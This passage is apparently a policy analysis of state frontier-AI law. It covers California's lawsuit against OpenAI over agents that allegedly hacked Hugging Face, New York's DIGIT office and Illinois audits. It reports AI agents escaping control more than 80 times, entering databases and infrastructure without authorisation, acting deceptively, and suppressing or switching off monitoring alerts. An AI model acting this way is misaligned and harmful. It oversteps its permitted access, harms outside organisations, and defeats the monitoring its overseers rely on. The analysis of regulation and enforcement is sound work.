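Bonta's main claim is that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". He says OpenAI knew its models were good at hacking and sometimes behaved deceptively, but removed their safeguards for testing and ran them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. In the weeks before the attack, OpenAI allegedly ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources. OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later.

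The complaint also accuses OpenAI of misleading users and the public. The company had assured them that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments, but Bonta says it was failing to follow its own internal policies at the time.

To show that the attack was not an isolated one, Bonta lists similar attacks that OpenAI and others identified after it. He says that OpenAI's agents attacked or gained unauthorised access to

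- databases of code that many applications depend on,
- informational websites that the public uses,
- foreign government databases containing health information,
- OpenAI's own infrastructure, where they obtained administrator-level access to critical systems.

According to the state, OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint's introduction doesn't define a loss of control, so the count could include minor escapes as well as serious attacks. The number still matters to the case because a pattern of incidents makes it easier to argue that OpenAI's testing endangers the public than a single break-in at one company, which looks like a private dispute.

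Bonta also says OpenAI obstructed his investigation. It answered the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew of. A lawsuit gives the state another way to get that information, since each side in a civil case can ask the court to make the other hand over relevant evidence.

#### OpenAI's response

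OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He described an "extensive and transparent effort" since July, including technical and independent reports and stronger safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI had also announced more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and more computing power for monitoring its models' thinking (Holtzclaw, 2026, *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI*).

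Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar break-ins by their models in July, so OpenAI can fairly complain about being singled out, but that doesn't address the claim that it misled people about its safeguards. The new measures may also help both sides in court, because they suggest that OpenAI is fixing the problem and that it could have done more before July.

#### Where SB 53 fits

The complaint's caption and opening paragraphs don't mention SB 53, and neither does Boone's report on the suit. The later counts could still involve SB 53, because the state could use a breach of it as the "unlawful" practice in its unfair competition claim.

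Several of the allegations closely match SB 53's duties anyway:

| What Bonta alleges | Nearest duty in SB 53 | Where the match is imperfect |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI broke its own internal policies | Follow the published framework | An internal policy may not be part of the framework |
| OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards | Make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Statements about testing may not concern risks on that scale |
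| OpenAI withheld details of loss-of-control incidents | Report critical safety incidents | Loss of control counts only if somebody dies or is injured |

The Attorney General may have a stronger reporting case over another event. According to Bonta, OpenAI reported in early October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. That sounds much like the deception category of critical safety incident. If the agents were doing ordinary work, OpenAI couldn't rely on the exclusion for evaluations.

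The state would still have to show that the agents used deception, rather than simply turning something off, and that the episode demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI may have reported the event to the Office of Emergency Services, but the report would be confidential.

#### Why the state used older law

One reason is probably that officials had already concluded that the Hugging Face attack didn't have to be reported under SB 53. The remedies also differ. SB 53's penalty section allows only monetary penalties, up to $1 million per violation. In the lawsuit, Bonta is asking the court to impose civil penalties, make OpenAI change its practices, and make it give up any profits from the practices he considers risky.

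The older laws also let a court consider whether OpenAI's conduct was dangerous, a question mostly outside SB 53. If OpenAI's framework had openly said that the company would test hacking agents with their safeguards off in a weakly protected environment, doing so would have complied with the framework. A judge could still find under nuisance law that the test put the public at risk. Bonta's argument that the attack was foreseeable and preventable resembles the reasonable care standard in SB 1047.

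States commonly use general law against AI companies. According to Boone, at least eight states were already suing OpenAI over harm from its chatbots, and the Florida Attorney General's Office relied on the state's unfair trade practices act and common law in its June 2026 complaint. California's choice to use general law is more revealing than Florida's because California had a law written specifically for frontier models.

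Bonta also had influence over OpenAI through the state's review of its restructuring. In October 2025, he said he had obtained concessions ensuring that "safety will be prioritized", according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a Politico report, describes a binding agreement that required an internal committee to review each model's safety and security. Because the agreement came from that review, it doesn't bind OpenAI's competitors.

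The lawsuit is still weak evidence that SB 53 has failed. Prosecutors often choose the broadest law available, and SB 53 doesn't prevent them from doing so. The clearer problem is that the state learned about the 80 incidents through an investigation it opened after a public scandal, although SB 53's reporting system was meant to alert officials to dangerous behaviour. If the legislature hadn't limited its definition of loss of control to cases involving death or injury, OpenAI might have had to report many of the incidents.

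A nuisance case under general law can take years, and a company can't easily tell in advance what a judge will consider too dangerous. A statute could set the standard before an accident, but SB 53 mostly leaves companies to set their own.

### New York's new office

New York is building a dedicated regulator, which California doesn't have. The Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) office will be part of the state's Department of Financial Services.

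Governor Hochul announced DIGIT's first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman, on 21 September 2026. Gilman is a technology lawyer who previously ran compliance at an AI security company (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). His background suits a law that mostly requires companies to file accurate documents, but the office will need technical staff to judge whether a risk assessment makes sense.

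#### Registration

New York opened registration for large frontier developers in November, two months before the rest of the law takes effect. From January, the law forbids them to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current filing. To register, a company has to file a disclosure statement and pay its share of the office's costs. It doesn't have to show that its models are safe, as a licence might require.

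A privately held developer must name everyone who has owned 5 percent or more at any time in the past five years, while a developer with a publicly traded parent must name only those who own at least 50 percent. PolicyRisk notes that the office will publish a list of the companies that have filed, without their contact details.

DIGIT can fine a company $1,000 a day for operating without a filing or for giving false information in one, but only after notice and a hearing. A company that never registered would owe about $365,000 a year plus its unpaid share of the costs, which is unlikely to worry a company with more than $500 million in revenue. The risk of openly breaking the law in the country's financial capital is probably a bigger deterrent.

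#### Reports

Large developers must send DIGIT a summary of their internal-use risk assessments every three months, unless the office agrees to another schedule. These summaries may be more useful than the incident reports, since companies have to send them even when nothing has gone wrong. OpenAI was testing its most dangerous agents internally, including an unreleased model that the public could not have used until months later.

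DIGIT also has wide discretion to pass reports to other government bodies. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange these reports confidentially through a platform financial regulators already use.

Sharing would help California in particular. If a developer discovered a reportable incident on 1 March, it would have to tell New York by 4 March but could wait until 16 March to tell California. DIGIT could close most of that gap by forwarding the report. Forwarded reports wouldn't cover incidents outside California's definition, because New York's definition is the same.

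#### Politics and whistleblowers

Hochul said in September that the state could look into safeguards such as a "kill switch", an idea from California's SB 1047. Attorney General Letitia James had issued an alert the week before about a portal where technology workers can report dangerous and potentially illegal AI development. The portal partly makes up for the RAISE Act's lack of whistleblower protections, but workers who use it will have to rely on other laws if their employer retaliates.

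A White House official told Newsday that "the most restrictive States should not dictate national AI policy". The federal task force on state AI laws could challenge New York's law before DIGIT brings its first case.

### Auditors in Illinois

Illinois's yearly outside audit could make violations much easier to prove. In the dispute over OpenAI's risk tiers, for example, an auditor with access to the company's unredacted files could ask for GPT-6 Astra's loss-of-control tier. If OpenAI had never assigned one, the auditor could note this in the audit report, which the company would have to publish in redacted form.

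That would probably settle the facts without a subpoena. The published copy could also help officials elsewhere, because a company that uses the same framework in all three states may have broken the same promise in each. A prosecutor in California would still have to prove the case under California law, but would know what to investigate.

Audits are a limited enforcement tool. The act has rules on auditor independence, but the company still chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor also only has to judge whether the company "substantially complied", and might conclude that it did even if a few tiers were missing.

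### Duties that are still untested

California's first summary of critical safety incidents is due in January 2027. It will be anonymous and aggregated, so it may contain little beyond the number and categories of incidents, especially if there were few. But a low number would still be informative, given that one company has acknowledged more than 80 losses of control. From the same date, the Attorney General must publish a yearly report on disclosures from employees, according to ZwillGen's *Artificial Intelligence* and the text of SB 53. The first report will give the first indication of whether staff at AI companies are using the law's whistleblower protections.

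| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| January 2027 | California's yearly reports on incidents and on employee disclosures |
| January 2027 | New York's duties on frameworks, incidents and internal-risk summaries |
| January 2027 | Most of the Illinois law |
| January 2028 | New York's yearly report, with any recommended changes to its law |
| January 2028 | Illinois's framework duty and first audit period |

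California's penalty section is also largely untested. No court has settled how many violations one missing assessment creates, how serious an omission must be to warrant a $1 million penalty, or which document counts when a company has two frameworks. The Attorney General could get answers by suing over the missing risk tiers. That case would be simpler than the one about Hugging Face because it depends mostly on documents OpenAI has already published.
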